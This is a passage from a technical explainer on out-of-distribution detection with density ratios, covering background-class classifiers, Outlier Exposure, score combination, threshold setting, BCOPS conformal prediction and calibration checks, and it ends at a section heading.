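Li and colleagues object that common detectors don't measure what their users want to know, which is whether an input comes from a different distribution. Detectors based on classifier confidence measure uncertainty about which known label to assign, while those based on features measure how far the network's internal representation of the input is from those of the training data.

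They argue that training a network only on known classes doesn't teach it the features that distinguish outliers. In one test, they trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, and a feature-based distance had an AUROC of 0.537. They also trained a simple classifier to separate known inputs from outliers using the features of large image networks. The classifier made errors even though it was trained on examples of both, so the features had lost some of the information that distinguishes them. Even with the largest network they tested, its AUROC on a difficult set of outliers was below 0.95.

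The density ratio makes the same objection precise. Zhang and Wischik show that ranking inputs by the entropy H(x) of the predicted class probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, is equivalent to using an outlier density proportional to

e^H(x) · p_known(x).

Entropy lies between 0 and log K, so this p₀ reweights known inputs by a factor between 1 and K, giving more weight to ambiguous ones. It has no mass where known inputs have none, which makes it a poor model of unrelated inputs, such as airplanes for a classifier of cats and dogs.

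This form of the objection does not apply to a detector trained on outliers. Its network has to learn features that separate known inputs from samples from p₀, and with perfect training its background output equals the probability that an input is an outlier under the training priors. Li and colleagues themselves call an extra class the most natural remedy for the mismatch.

But they find that it works only if the training outliers resemble the test outliers. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outlier class, and tested it on the other 96 classes of CIFAR-100. It classified bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice. The detector had learned to separate "keyboard or porcupine" from "cup or skyscraper", and hamsters and mice are more like porcupines than cups or skyscrapers. In this sense the objection still holds, because the ratio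 measures whether an input is more typical of the known classes or of p₀, while the user wanted to know whether it belongs to a known class at all.

An outlier sample can also be too broad. Li and colleagues tested Outlier Exposure, which trains an ordinary classifier to be uncertain on outliers. It improved detection of most kinds of unfamiliar object, though not of handwritten digits, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on known objects altered by, for example, a change of style or lower image quality. Their test doesn't show whether a background class has the same effect, but a developer should check that the outlier sample doesn't include altered versions of inputs the detector should accept.

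The best reply to the objection is that no detector can solve the user's problem as stated. Järve and colleagues cite Fang and colleagues' proof that no method can learn to detect every possible outlier perfectly from known data alone. A detector without an outlier sample still has to make an assumption about outliers, which may be hidden in the pixel coordinates, a kernel width or an entropy formula. An explicit p₀ lets other people inspect, criticise and improve the assumption.

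An explicit p₀ also gives a guarantee beyond its own distribution. Let q be the density of the outliers in deployment, and suppose that q(x) ≤ C p₀(x) for every x and some constant C. Adding up both sides over the inputs that the detector accepts shows that

share of q accepted ≤ C × share of p₀ accepted.

The bound holds even if the estimated ratios are poor, because it uses only the actual share of p₀ that the detector accepts. But it does depend on coverage, so no finite C exists for hamsters, which neither cups nor skyscrapers cover.

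A broader outlier sample can also weaken the bound. If p₀ is an equal mixture of 100 kinds of outlier, C is 100 for a deployment in which all outliers are of one kind. A detector that accepts only 0.5% of the mixture could then accept up to 50% of the outliers in deployment, because all its errors might fall on that kind.

Li and colleagues doubt that developers can collect representative outliers for tasks like autonomous driving, where each surprise is different. This is easier in the clinic, where doctors can list most of the other diseases that lead to the same blood test and decide which would be most dangerous to miss. Raising the share of one disease in the outlier sample from 1% to 20% lowers its C from 100 to 5, so a detector that accepts 0.5% of the new mixture accepts at most 2.5% of patients with that disease.

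## Combining the ratios into one decision

With the outlier sample fixed, the classifier gives K density ratios per input, which the detector must combine into a single decision to accept or reject the input. The best way to combine them depends mostly on whether the outliers in deployment follow p₀. This section starts with the case where they do.

### The weighted sum

Let wₖ be the share of class k among the known inputs in deployment, with the shares adding up to one. A random known input then has the density p_known(x) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(x). This leaves only two distributions, p_known and p₀, so the Neyman–Pearson lemma applies and the best score is their ratio:

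p_known(x)/p₀(x) = Σₖ wₖ rₖ(x).

For the input x from the A/B example, the ratios are 0.67 for A and 6.7 for B. If both classes are equally common in deployment, the weighted sum is 3.7. If 80% of the known inputs belong to A, as in the photograph archive, the weighted sum is 1.9.

By the inverse formula, 1 − η₀(x) increases with Σₖ ωₖ rₖ(x) over the known classes. A detector that rejects inputs with a high η₀ therefore already ranks them by such a weighted sum, but with the training weights in place of the deployment shares. Small errors in the shares do little harm, because the sum is correct to within a factor of two if every share is.

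### The largest ratio

The score maxₖ rₖ(x) needs no class shares. It is high if at least one known class fits the input much better than the outlier distribution does.

When the known classes hardly overlap, only one ratio is large at any input, so the sum is roughly wₖ rₖ for that class. If the shares are also equal, the sum and the maximum rank inputs in almost the same order. With equal shares, the sum always lies between 1/K of the maximum and the maximum itself, even when the classes overlap.

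The weighted sum and the maximum differ more when the classes have unequal shares. Suppose B makes up only 1% of known inputs and A makes up the rest. One input has ratios of 0.1 for A and 20 for B, and another has 0.5 for A and 0 for B. The weighted sums are 0.30 and 0.50, so the second input ranks higher, although the first is a fairly typical member of B. This ranking is correct if rejecting any known input is equally bad, because a detector that does poorly on B still makes few mistakes in total. The maximum gives 20 and 0.5, so the first input ranks higher. The maximum is better if the detector has to work for every class, or if the shares are unknown or likely to change.

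Summing the scores of all known classes has an advantage at the boundaries between those classes. *RbA* (Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022) applies the sum to street scenes, where a network labels every pixel and has to find objects of unknown kinds. Pixels on the boundary between two known classes receive moderate scores for both, so a detector that uses only the largest score mistakes many of them for outliers. With the sum, the two moderate scores together count as evidence that the pixel is known. The paper reports a considerably lower rate of false alarms on all its datasets.

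Their class scores are not density ratios, and the problem is milder for ratios. Class A's posterior falls when class B also fits the input, but r_A doesn't change. Where two equally common classes have equal ratios, the maximum ratio equals the sum, while the largest posterior is only half the total for the known classes.

Estimation errors also affect the sum less than the maximum when there are many classes. Suppose an outlier's 100 true ratios are equal, and the logarithm of each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.5. The largest of the 100 errors is typically about 1.25, which makes the maximum about 3.5 times too large. The sum of the estimates is only about 13% too large.

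### The cost rule

Let c be the cost of a missed outlier divided by the cost of a false alarm, which is the rejection of a known input. If η₀′(x) is the outlier posterior under the deployment priors, accepting x has an expected cost of c η₀′(x) and rejecting it costs 1 − η₀′(x). Rejection is cheaper when 1 − η₀′(x) < c η₀′(x). Writing both sides in terms of the ratios and cancelling their common denominator gives the rule:

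reject x when Σₖ πₖ rₖ(x) < π₀ c,

where every π is a deployment prior. In the A/B example with priors of 0.475, 0.475 and 0.05, the left-hand side is 3.48. The detector should reject x only if c exceeds 3.48/0.05, or about 70. With priors of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, it should do so once c exceeds 3.7.

The left-hand side is the weighted sum multiplied by 1 − π₀, so costs again affect only the threshold. Paplhám and colleagues contrast this with selective prediction, in which a model abstains to avoid wrong predictions. The best score for that task is the expected loss of the prediction.

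Many detectors have to do both, because they also label the inputs they accept. Suppose the loss is 1 for accepting an outlier or mislabelling a known input, 0 for labelling a known input correctly, and d for any rejection. Accepting x with label k then has an expected loss of 1 − ηₖ′(x), so the detector should accept x when its largest known-class posterior exceeds 1 − d. This is Chow's 1970 rejection rule applied to K + 1 classes. The best score for this task is therefore the largest known-class posterior, which is a different function of the same ratios. With few outliers in deployment, x has a posterior of 0.896 for B, so the detector should accept it if d exceeds 0.104.

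### Three scores from one classifier

Bitterwolf and colleagues compare three ways of scoring an input with a K + 1-class classifier. Let qₖ(x) again be the probability of class k given that x is known.

- s₁ = 1 − η₀ is the probability that the input is known.
- s₂ = maxₖ ηₖ is the largest known-class posterior, which equals s₁ maxₖ qₖ.
- s₃ = s₂ + (1 − s₁)/K adds an equal share of the outlier probability.

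Substituting s₂ into the third formula gives s₃ = 1/K + s₁(maxₖ qₖ − 1/K). If the classifier assigns equal probability to every known class, the term in brackets is zero and s₃ takes its lowest possible value, even if the input is certain to belong to a known class.

The following outputs for two known classes show that the scores can disagree.

| Output (class 1, class 2, outlier) | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
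|---|---|---|---|
| (0.35, 0.35, 0.30) | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| (0.60, 0.02, 0.38) | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| (0.50, 0.50, 0) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.45, 0, 0.55) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.73 |

In the top two rows, s₁ is higher for (0.35, 0.35, 0.30), while s₂ and s₃ are higher for (0.60, 0.02, 0.38). In the bottom two rows, s₁ and s₂ are higher for the input that is certainly known, but s₃ is higher for the other input, which is more likely than not to be an outlier.

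Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the weakness of s₃ with one-euro coins. One side of the coin is the same in every country, and the other has a national design. Suppose a classifier has to name the issuing country, half of the training photographs show the common side, and the outliers are poker chips. For the common side, the best possible classifier gives each of the K countries a probability of 1/K. s₃ is then 1/K, the same as for a poker chip, so no threshold can separate the two. A classifier with a background class can easily distinguish coins from chips, so s₁ works well.

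The score s₂ also works, but with less room for error. With 20 countries, the common side has an s₂ of only 0.05. A threshold that accepts 95% of coins must be below that, so a chip with a posterior of 0.06 for a single country would pass.

### How training with outliers leads to these scores

Outlier Exposure, a method by Hendrycks and colleagues, trains a K-class classifier with the uniform target for outliers described earlier and gives the outlier term a weight of λ. Let f₁, …, f_K be the output at x, and let s₁ be the probability that x is known when the outliers have λ times the total weight of the known inputs. Up to a constant factor, the expected loss at x is

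−Σₖ [s₁ qₖ + (1 − s₁)/K] log fₖ.

The bracketed numbers add up to one, so this is a cross-entropy, and it is lowest when each fₖ equals its bracketed number. The largest output is then s₁ maxₖ qₖ + (1 − s₁)/K, which is s₃. A detector that trains with Outlier Exposure and thresholds the largest class probability therefore implicitly uses s₃.

Energy-based training instead controls the energy E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ(x)), which ordinary training leaves undetermined. Its loss is the usual cross-entropy plus squared penalties on known inputs with energy above a margin m_in and on outliers with energy below a higher margin m_out.

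Because the energy can change without affecting the class probabilities, a sufficiently flexible network can minimise the two parts separately. Between the margins, the expected energy penalty is proportional to

s₁ (E − m_in)² + (1 − s₁)(m_out − E)²,

where s₁ gives equal total weight to known inputs and outliers. Setting the derivative to zero gives

E = s₁ m_in + (1 − s₁) m_out.

The optimal energy falls linearly as s₁ rises. With margins of −20 and −5, for example, an input with s₁ = 0.9 should have an energy of −18.5. Ranking inputs by negative energy is therefore the same as ranking them by s₁, so training on outliers removes the ambiguity in the energy.

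These results describe perfect training. Two methods with the same ideal score may still differ after a finite number of training steps.

### What the scores achieve in practice

In 2022, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the methods with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the known data. They took outliers from OpenImages, which has nearly nine million photographs, and shrank them to CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels. They used the same network architecture, image augmentation and training schedule for the background-class, Outlier Exposure and two-model detectors. For the energy detector, they fine-tuned an ordinary classifier for ten passes.

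s₁, s₂ and s₃ all come from one background-class network, so any differences in their results are due to the choice of score. The table gives FPR95 with CIFAR-10 as the known data.

| Test outliers | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages, held-out photographs | 0.05% | 1.65% | 1.74% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 2.4% | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| CelebA (faces) | 1.0% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| Smooth noise | 0.0% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
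| 80 Million Tiny Images | 56.4% | 44.6% | 44.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0% | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| Mean, excluding OpenImages | 18.8% | 16.5% | 16.6% |

The mean also includes uniform noise and classroom scenes, which all three scores detected almost perfectly.

On held-out OpenImages photographs, where the test outliers follow p₀, s₁ is almost perfect, as the theory predicts. It is also the best score on house numbers, faces and smooth noise. s₂ and s₃ have better averages only because they do better on CIFAR-100 and Tiny Images, the two hardest test sets.

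Both CIFAR collections are subsets of Tiny Images, so the background output may have partly learned to tell OpenImages photographs from Tiny Images ones, a distinction that would not help with CIFAR-100. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that even a different resizing method can let a network separate the training outliers perfectly.

When they took the training outliers from Tiny Images instead, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell from 72.0% to 24.8% for s₁ and from 55.2% to 24.1% for s₂. They left out one form of image augmentation in these runs, but the difference is far too large to ignore. A better outlier sample helped much more than a better score, and it nearly eliminated the difference between the two scores. (The creators of Tiny Images have withdrawn the collection because it contains offensive images, so developers need another source.)

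With CIFAR-100 as the known data and OpenImages as the outliers, the order of the scores by mean FPR95 reverses. It is 31.1% for s₁, 33.3% for s₂ and 33.4% for s₃. The mean AUROC, however, is still lower for s₁ than for s₂, at 88.4% against 90.5%. Averaged over five combinations of known data and outlier sample, FPR95 is 19.3% for s₁, 19.6% for both s₂ and s₃, 19.5% for Outlier Exposure and 60.8% for an ordinary classifier. On average, training on outliers therefore affects FPR95 far more than the choice among these scores does.

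The experiments also compared ways of training the discriminator and classifier that s₃ combines. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the mean FPR95 was 21.4% when the two were separate models and 16.1% when they shared all but the last layer of one network. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 41.9% and 33.1%. Combining the jointly trained discriminator with the separately trained classifier worked about as well, at 16.0% for CIFAR-10 and 33.4% for CIFAR-100. A developer who wants to keep an existing classifier can therefore train a new discriminator jointly with a second classifier, then discard the second one.

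### Why class confidence can help

If the outliers in deployment have a density q that differs from p₀, the ideal score is p_known/q rather than p_known/p₀. The two are related by

p_known(x)/q(x) = [p_known(x)/p₀(x)] · [p₀(x)/q(x)].

The last factor is small for kinds of outlier that are more common in deployment than in the training sample. A developer can't calculate it without knowing q, but class confidence may be a rough substitute. Suppose a detector trained on the CIFAR-10 classes is shown a bear, and its outlier sample contained no bears. The background output might give the bear an s₁ of 0.95, the same as for an ordinary dog. If the classifier is undecided between dog, deer and horse, with a largest qₖ of 0.5, the bear's s₂ is only 0.48. The dog's s₂, with a largest qₖ of 0.98, is 0.93.

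The product s₂ is high only if the discriminator and the classifier both support acceptance. In terms of densities, using s₂ is equivalent to assuming an outlier distribution proportional to

m(x) / maxₖ qₖ(x),

where m is the density of all training inputs, including the known ones. Dividing p_known by this expression gives s₂ up to a constant factor. The assumed outliers resemble the training data as a whole, but ambiguous inputs have up to K times as much weight.

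This assumption is reasonable for a bear that resembles several known animals. It fails for an unfamiliar animal that closely resembles only one of them, since the classifier may be very confident about that animal. The assumption also makes the detector reject more known inputs that are hard to label, such as Li and colleagues' photographs with several objects.

Bitterwolf and colleagues got mixed results when they trained CIFAR-10 detectors with a deliberately poor outlier sample, consisting only of house numbers. Using s₂ instead of s₁ raised the background-class network's mean FPR95 from 54% to 63%, but also raised its mean AUROC from 84% to 90%. For the shared two-model network, the same change lowered FPR95 from 73% to 46%.

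They recommend s₂ as the safest choice when the developer doesn't know what outliers to expect, and leave open whether it can ever be fundamentally worse than s₃. This advice seems reasonable unless the developer has a representative outlier sample, like the doctors who can list the other diseases. In that case, s₁ adjusted to the deployment priors is the better choice.

### Newer comparisons of methods trained with outliers

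Researchers in 2026 still compare new methods with Outlier Exposure. *GEODE* (2026), for example, reruns Outlier Exposure and a variant called MixOE as its baselines for training on real outlier images. MixOE blends known images with outliers.

In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that the uniform target is too crude. If the known classes are cat, dog and truck, a school bus is an outlier, but it resembles a truck much more than a cat. They divide the network's own logits for each outlier by a learned number greater than one and use the resulting softer probabilities as the target. The optimal output is then no longer s₃, because the outlier term differs between classes. They report that FPR95 on the OpenOOD benchmarks is 0.64% to 9.11% lower than with Outlier Exposure. Their theoretical argument is weaker. They show that the uniform target lowers an upper bound on the difference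 between the average scores of known inputs and outliers, but a higher upper bound doesn't guarantee a larger difference.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) compared three ways of training on the same 1,600 outlier images. The known data were photographs of apple leaves in five classes, four of them diseases. None of the test outliers came from the collections used in training. The table gives AUROC.

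| Training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, largest class probability | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Background class | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Shah calls the background class, which has the best result in the comparison, an upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking because it uses labelled outliers during training. But Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning use the same images and also require them to be labelled as outliers.

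The background-class network started from general ImageNet weights, while the other two methods fine-tuned the finished leaf classifier, so the background class may not fully explain the difference in results. Leaf photographs are also a narrow category that is easy to separate from most other images, so the results don't show how a network with a background class would classify an unfamiliar leaf disease.

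Outliers from the same source as the known data remain difficult to detect. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as known data and 800 others as training outliers. Outlier Exposure had an FPR95 of 69.2% and an AUROC of 85.8%. The paper's own method, RecOE, lowered FPR95 to 63.6% but also lowered AUROC to 80.8%. Which method is better depends on whether the developer intends to operate near the 95% threshold.

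### Setting the threshold

The cost rule gives a threshold directly, but it requires accurate ratios, priors and costs. Developers usually choose the threshold from held-out known inputs instead, which requires only a good ranking. A developer who wants to accept 95% of known inputs sorts the scores of 1,000 held-out examples and places the threshold just above the 50th lowest. The examples must be new to the network, because it tends to give training inputs higher scores.

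The size of the held-out sample limits the precision of the rejection rate. The true rate varies around 5% with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 2.2 points for 100.

An overall threshold also depends on the class mix. Suppose 10 of every 11 held-out inputs belong to A, and the threshold rejects 2% of A and 35% of B. The overall rejection rate is then 5%, as intended. If A and B become equally common in deployment, the detector will reject 18.5% of known inputs, even though neither class has changed.

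Setting a separate threshold for each class avoids this problem. The developer chooses tₖ so that 95% of the held-out members of class k have rₖ > tₖ, and the detector accepts an input if it passes the threshold of at least one class. Every class has an acceptance rate of about 95% or higher, whatever the class mix. This is the maximum rule applied to rₖ/tₖ. The prior correction multiplies rₖ and tₖ by the same factor, so it cancels and the developer can omit it.

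The drawback is that an outlier has K chances to pass. If each of 100 classes accepts a different 0.5% of outliers, the detector accepts half of them. Small classes are also a problem because with 20 held-out examples of B, the standard deviation of its rejection rate is 4.9 percentage points, about as large as the target.

Neither kind of threshold controls the share of outliers that the detector accepts. The developer can estimate this share on held-out outliers, but the estimate applies only to outliers drawn from p₀.

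### Prediction sets from unlabelled deployment data

*Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) presents BCOPS, a method that replaces the outlier sample with the unlabelled inputs from deployment. BCOPS returns a set of plausible labels for each input, and an empty set means the input is an outlier.

For each known class, they look for an acceptance region that contains at least a share 1 − α of that class and as few deployment inputs as possible. The Neyman–Pearson argument gives the solution: accept label k when pₖ(x)/p_test(x) is above a threshold, where p_test is the density of all deployment inputs. This density includes the known classes as well as the outliers, so the ratio has an extreme form of the contamination discussed for outlier samples. By Bayes' rule,

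pₖ(x)/p_test(x) = ηₖ′(x)/πₖ,

with deployment priors and posteriors on the right. For a single class, ranking inputs by this ratio is therefore the same as ranking them by the probability that they belong to class k. As with s₂, an input that could belong to either of two known classes has a lower value for both.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the labelled training data and the unlabelled deployment data into two halves each.
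2. For each class k, use the first halves to train a binary classifier that separates the examples of class k from the deployment inputs. Its output rises with pₖ/p_test and serves as the score.
3. Score a deployment input from the second half, and compare it with the scores of the class-k examples in the second half. Include label k unless the input ranks among the lowest α or so.
4. Exchange the halves and repeat, so that every deployment input receives a set.

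Step 3 is an example of conformal prediction, which turns any score into a set with guaranteed coverage. Suppose there are 99 held-out examples of class k and α is 0.05. If the new input also comes from class k, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among theirs. BCOPS omits label k only for the lowest four ranks, so it includes the correct label with 96% probability.

Guan and Tibshirani prove that the set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α for each known class. The guarantee holds for finite samples and any classifier, even if the proportions of classes and outliers differ between training and deployment. A set that contains the correct label isn't empty, so BCOPS also wrongly rejects at most a fraction α of each known class on average.

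The guarantee requires each known class to have the same distribution in deployment as in training, so it could fail for known inputs from a new camera, for example. It also holds only on average over each class, so one recognisable subgroup may have a much higher error rate. And a set can satisfy the guarantee while containing several wrong labels.

Most importantly, the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to outliers. If the binary classifiers returned random scores, each label would still enter the set about 95% of the time, and BCOPS would accept almost every outlier. A simulation in the paper shows that good coverage doesn't ensure good outlier detection. It used ten-dimensional data from two known classes, plus outliers that made up a third of the test inputs. It compared BCOPS with two alternatives that use the same conformal step but put a constant density or the training density in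 the denominator.

| Denominator | Coverage, class 1 | Coverage, class 2 | Outliers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant density | 96% | 97% | 46% |
| Training density | 94% | 95% | 20% |
| Deployment density (BCOPS) | 96% | 97% | 84% |

All three methods have about the promised coverage, but the share of outliers they reject varies by a factor of four.

Guan and Tibshirani therefore estimate this share separately. Suppose 900 of 1,000 deployment inputs are known, BCOPS returns an empty set for 3% of known inputs, and there are 110 empty sets in total. About 27 of these come from known inputs, so the other 83 come from the 100 outliers, a rejection rate of 83%. The number of known inputs is hard to find. They estimate it from regions where a known class has typical scores, assuming that outliers never fall there. If some outliers do, they are counted as known inputs, and the estimate can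 miss the outliers that most resemble the known data.

They also tested BCOPS on records of network connections. The known classes were normal traffic and two common attacks, and other types of attack appeared only in the test data, where they made up about 3.5% of the connections. An ordinary random forest, which averages many decision trees, labelled more than half of these new attacks as normal. BCOPS with random forests rejected 97.3% of them, while its sets still contained the correct label for 99.9% of the known traffic. On handwritten digits, with 0 to 5 as the known classes, BCOPS was the best of the three methods at rejecting 6 to 9, but slightly worse than the version with the training density at labelling the known digits.

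Because the denominator uses deployment inputs, the developer doesn't have to guess what the outliers will look like. If hamsters appear in deployment, the comparison sample will include them. But BCOPS needs a batch of inputs before it can evaluate any of them, and Guan and Tibshirani leave the case of a single new input to future work. Rare outliers are also hard to learn from. If one input in 1,000 is an outlier, a batch of 10,000 contains about ten.

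A developer who has to decide on each input as it arrives can still use the conformal step. It works with any score fixed before the held-out examples are used, including the ratios rₖ from a classifier with a background class. The coverage guarantee for the known classes stays the same, but how well the method rejects outliers again depends on the choice of p₀.

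## Checking that the estimated ratios are right

The cost rule, the weighted sum and any posterior for a new deployment need accurate ratios, not just a good ranking. But a classifier can label almost every input correctly while its ratios are wrong by orders of magnitude.

Suppose a classifier trained with equal weights for one known class and the outliers outputs η₁ = 0.999 and η₀ = 0.001 for some input, so its estimated ratio is 999. Another classifier outputs 0.9999 and 0.0001, so its estimate is 9,999. Both label the input as known, so their accuracy is the same. If the true outlier probability is 0.001, the second classifier's expected cross-entropy at this input is only 0.0014 higher than the first's.

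Finding the right value of η₀ takes a lot of data. Among 1,000 training inputs like this one, a developer should expect one outlier if η₀ is 0.001 and 0.1 outliers if it is 0.0001. The probability of seeing no outliers is 37% in the first case and 90% in the second, so a sample without outliers is compatible with both values.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 10% of the inputs to which it gives an outlier probability of 10% should be outliers. The held-out data used to check calibration must have the same class weights as the training loss. Suppose known inputs and outliers had equal weight in training, but the held-out set has 9,000 known inputs and 1,000 outliers. Then only 10% of the held-out inputs for which the classifier correctly outputs η₀ = 0.5 are outliers. Counting each held-out outlier nine times restores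 the expected 50%.

Calibration plots often divide the probabilities into ten equal intervals, which is too coarse for ratios. With equal weights, the interval from η₀ = 0 to 0.1 contains every ratio above 9. It is better to group the held-out inputs by their estimated log rₖ. Since pₖ = rₖ p₀, the following should hold in each group:

(share of class k in the group) / (share of outliers in the group) = mean of rₖ over the outliers in the group.

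Each share is computed within a single class, so this version needs no weights. Suppose 2% of the held-out outliers fall in a group where their estimated r_B averages 6.7. Then about 13% of the held-out examples of B should fall in the same group. If 27% do, the estimated ratios in this group are about half what they should be.

A calibrated classifier may still be useless. If it ignores the input and always outputs the class weights used in training, every estimated ratio is 1 and the calibration check finds no error. The developer therefore also has to look at AUROC or held-out cross-entropy.

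### Temperature scaling and label smoothing

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct overconfident classifiers. It divides every logit by a constant T, usually chosen to minimise the cross-entropy on held-out data. The log ratio becomes

log rₖ = (zₖ − z₀)/T + log(ω₀/ωₖ).

A temperature above 1 brings the posteriors closer together, while the prior correction stays the same. Label smoothing also brings them closer, but it mostly affects extreme values. The table shows both effects for one known class with equal weights.

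| True ratio | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After scaling correct logits with T = 2 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| After training with 10% label smoothing | 1 | 6.6 | 16.0 | 18.6 |

If a network's logit differences are all twice as large as they should be, T = 2 corrects them exactly. A single temperature can't correct a network that is overconfident about some inputs and underconfident about others. The held-out data also need to be weighted as in training, because T would otherwise partly compensate for the different class mix.

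When there is only one known class, neither technique changes the order of inputs, but temperature scaling can when there are several. In the A/B example, the prior corrections are 2 for A and 20 for B. If one input has r_A = 10, another has r_B = 8, and the other known class is negligible for both, scaling with T = 2 changes the estimates to 4.5 and 12.6, which reverses their order by largest ratio. This happens because scaling leaves a ratio unchanged where ηₖ = η₀, which is at 2 for A and 20 for B.

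With label smoothing in the same example, the estimate of r_B always lies between 0.71 and 560. Even an input that is certainly an outlier would look only slightly less typical of B than of the outliers, unless the developer first removes the smoothing from the outputs.

### Two identities to test on held-out data

If p₀ and pₖ are positive for the same inputs, correct ratios satisfy two identities:

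E_{p₀}[rₖ(x)] = ∫ p₀(x) · pₖ(x)/p₀(x) dx = ∫ pₖ(x) dx = 1

E_{pₖ}[1/rₖ(x)] = ∫ pₖ(x) · p₀(x)/pₖ(x) dx = ∫ p₀(x) dx = 1.

The mean ratio over held-out outliers should therefore be close to 1, and so should the mean inverse ratio over held-out examples of class k. If some outliers lie where class k has no mass, the mean inverse ratio instead equals the share of outliers that lie where class k has mass.

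Some methods enforce the first identity during training. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (Choi, Liao and Ermon, 2021) describes how KLIEP, the procedure behind the Kullback–Leibler objective compared earlier, constrains the ratio's mean over the denominator sample to be 1. Such a method passes the test on its training data by construction, so the test is informative only on new data.

A wrong prior correction multiplies every estimate by a constant C. The mean ratio over outliers is then C, and the mean inverse ratio over class k is 1/C. If a developer sets B to the count ratio of 20 when the loss weights require 5.5, these means are about 3.6 and 0.28. The inverted correction, which makes r_B 400 times too small, gives means of 0.0025 and 400.

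Other errors produce different patterns. The table gives the exact means for one known class, when the outliers are normally distributed with mean 0 and the known inputs with mean 1, both with variance 1.

| Estimated ratio | Mean ratio over outliers | Mean inverse ratio over the known class |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 |
| 3.6 times too large | 3.6 | 0.28 |
| Log ratio half as large as it should be | 0.88 | 0.88 |
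| Log ratio twice as large as it should be | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both means are below 1 for any pair of distributions when the log ratios are too small by a common factor, and above 1 when they are too large by a common factor. The last row shows that an uninformative estimate passes both tests.

The tests also miss any error that the training and held-out data share. If 5% of the outliers in each set are mislabeled known inputs, the classifier correctly estimates the ratio to the contaminated distribution, and both means are still 1.

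### When the means stop being useful

The tests become unreliable when the distributions are far apart. Let the outliers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the known inputs one with mean m, both with variance 1. The density ratio is

r(x) = exp(mx − m²/2).

Its mean over outliers is 1 for every m, but its variance grows rapidly. Squaring r gives exp(2mx − m²). The mean of exp(2mx) under p₀ is exp(2m²), so

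E_{p₀}[r²] = exp(2m² − m²) = exp(m²).

The variance of r is therefore exp(m²) − 1, and dividing it by the number of outliers gives the squared standard error of the sample mean.

| Distance m | Mean of r² | Standard error with 1,000 outliers | Outliers needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 170 |
| 2 | 55 | 0.23 | 5,400 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 2.8 | 810,000 |
| 6 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 2 million | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

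At m = 6, almost all of the true mean comes from outliers near x = 6, but a sample of 1,000 outliers usually has only one or two values above 3. In roughly nine out of ten such samples, the mean ratio is below 0.1, even though every ratio is exactly right. By symmetry, the mean inverse ratio over the known class is usually as low. This pair of low means looks like the pattern for log ratios that are too small. A warning sign of this sampling problem is that one or two inputs contribute most of the sum.

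Comparing shares within groups is more robust because the developer can restrict the comparison to groups with moderate ratios. At m = 6, however, only about 13 of 1,000 outliers and 13 of 1,000 known inputs have a ratio between 0.01 and 100. With so few inputs, the comparison could detect a tenfold error in this range but could hardly detect a 20% error.

### The density-chasm problem

The lack of overlap affects training as well as testing. With 1,000 samples from each distribution and m = 6, the best classifier puts its boundary at x = 3 and misclassifies only about 3 of the 2,000 points. A logistic model here has the form log r = w(x − 3), where the correct w is 6. Setting w to 3 or 12 leaves the boundary where it is, so the same points are misclassified. The loss is lower at w = 6 only because of the few points near the boundary.

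The standard error of w is about 1.6, by a standard large-sample calculation. For a typical known input at x = 6, the true ratio is e¹⁸, or about 66 million. An error of 1.6 in w makes the estimate of this ratio about 120 times too large or too small. In about one in six samples, every known input lies above every outlier. The loss then keeps falling as w grows, so training has no finite solution.

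Choi and colleagues use an example like this to show that the number of samples needed to avoid such solutions grows exponentially with the squared distance. At a distance of 10, only one input in 3.5 million lies on the wrong side of the boundary.

*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) named this the density-chasm problem. When two distributions are far apart, a classifier can reach almost perfect accuracy with a poor estimate of the ratio. The paper reports the problem when the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio over the numerator distribution, exceeds about 20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For the two normal distributions, the KL divergence is m²/2, which is 18 nats at m = 6.

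They also showed that a finite sample is enough to cause the problem. In their example, the two normal distributions have standard deviations of 10⁻⁶ and 1. Their one-parameter model could represent the true ratio, and a grid search ruled out optimisation failure, but the estimate from 10,000 samples was still far from correct. The error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially. The KL divergence in this example is 13 nats, so 20 nats is only a rule of thumb, and estimates can fail below it.

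Slow optimisation can further reduce the accuracy of the estimated ratios. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) shows that the logistic loss becomes flatter around its optimum as two distributions become more different, so wrong parameters increase the loss only slightly.

A detector can tolerate the problem in the normal example because every positive w ranks the inputs in the same order. AUROC is therefore nearly perfect, and a threshold set on held-out known inputs works well. With images, the error can differ between directions in the input space, so unfamiliar inputs between the two samples may be ranked incorrectly.

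### Remedies and their costs

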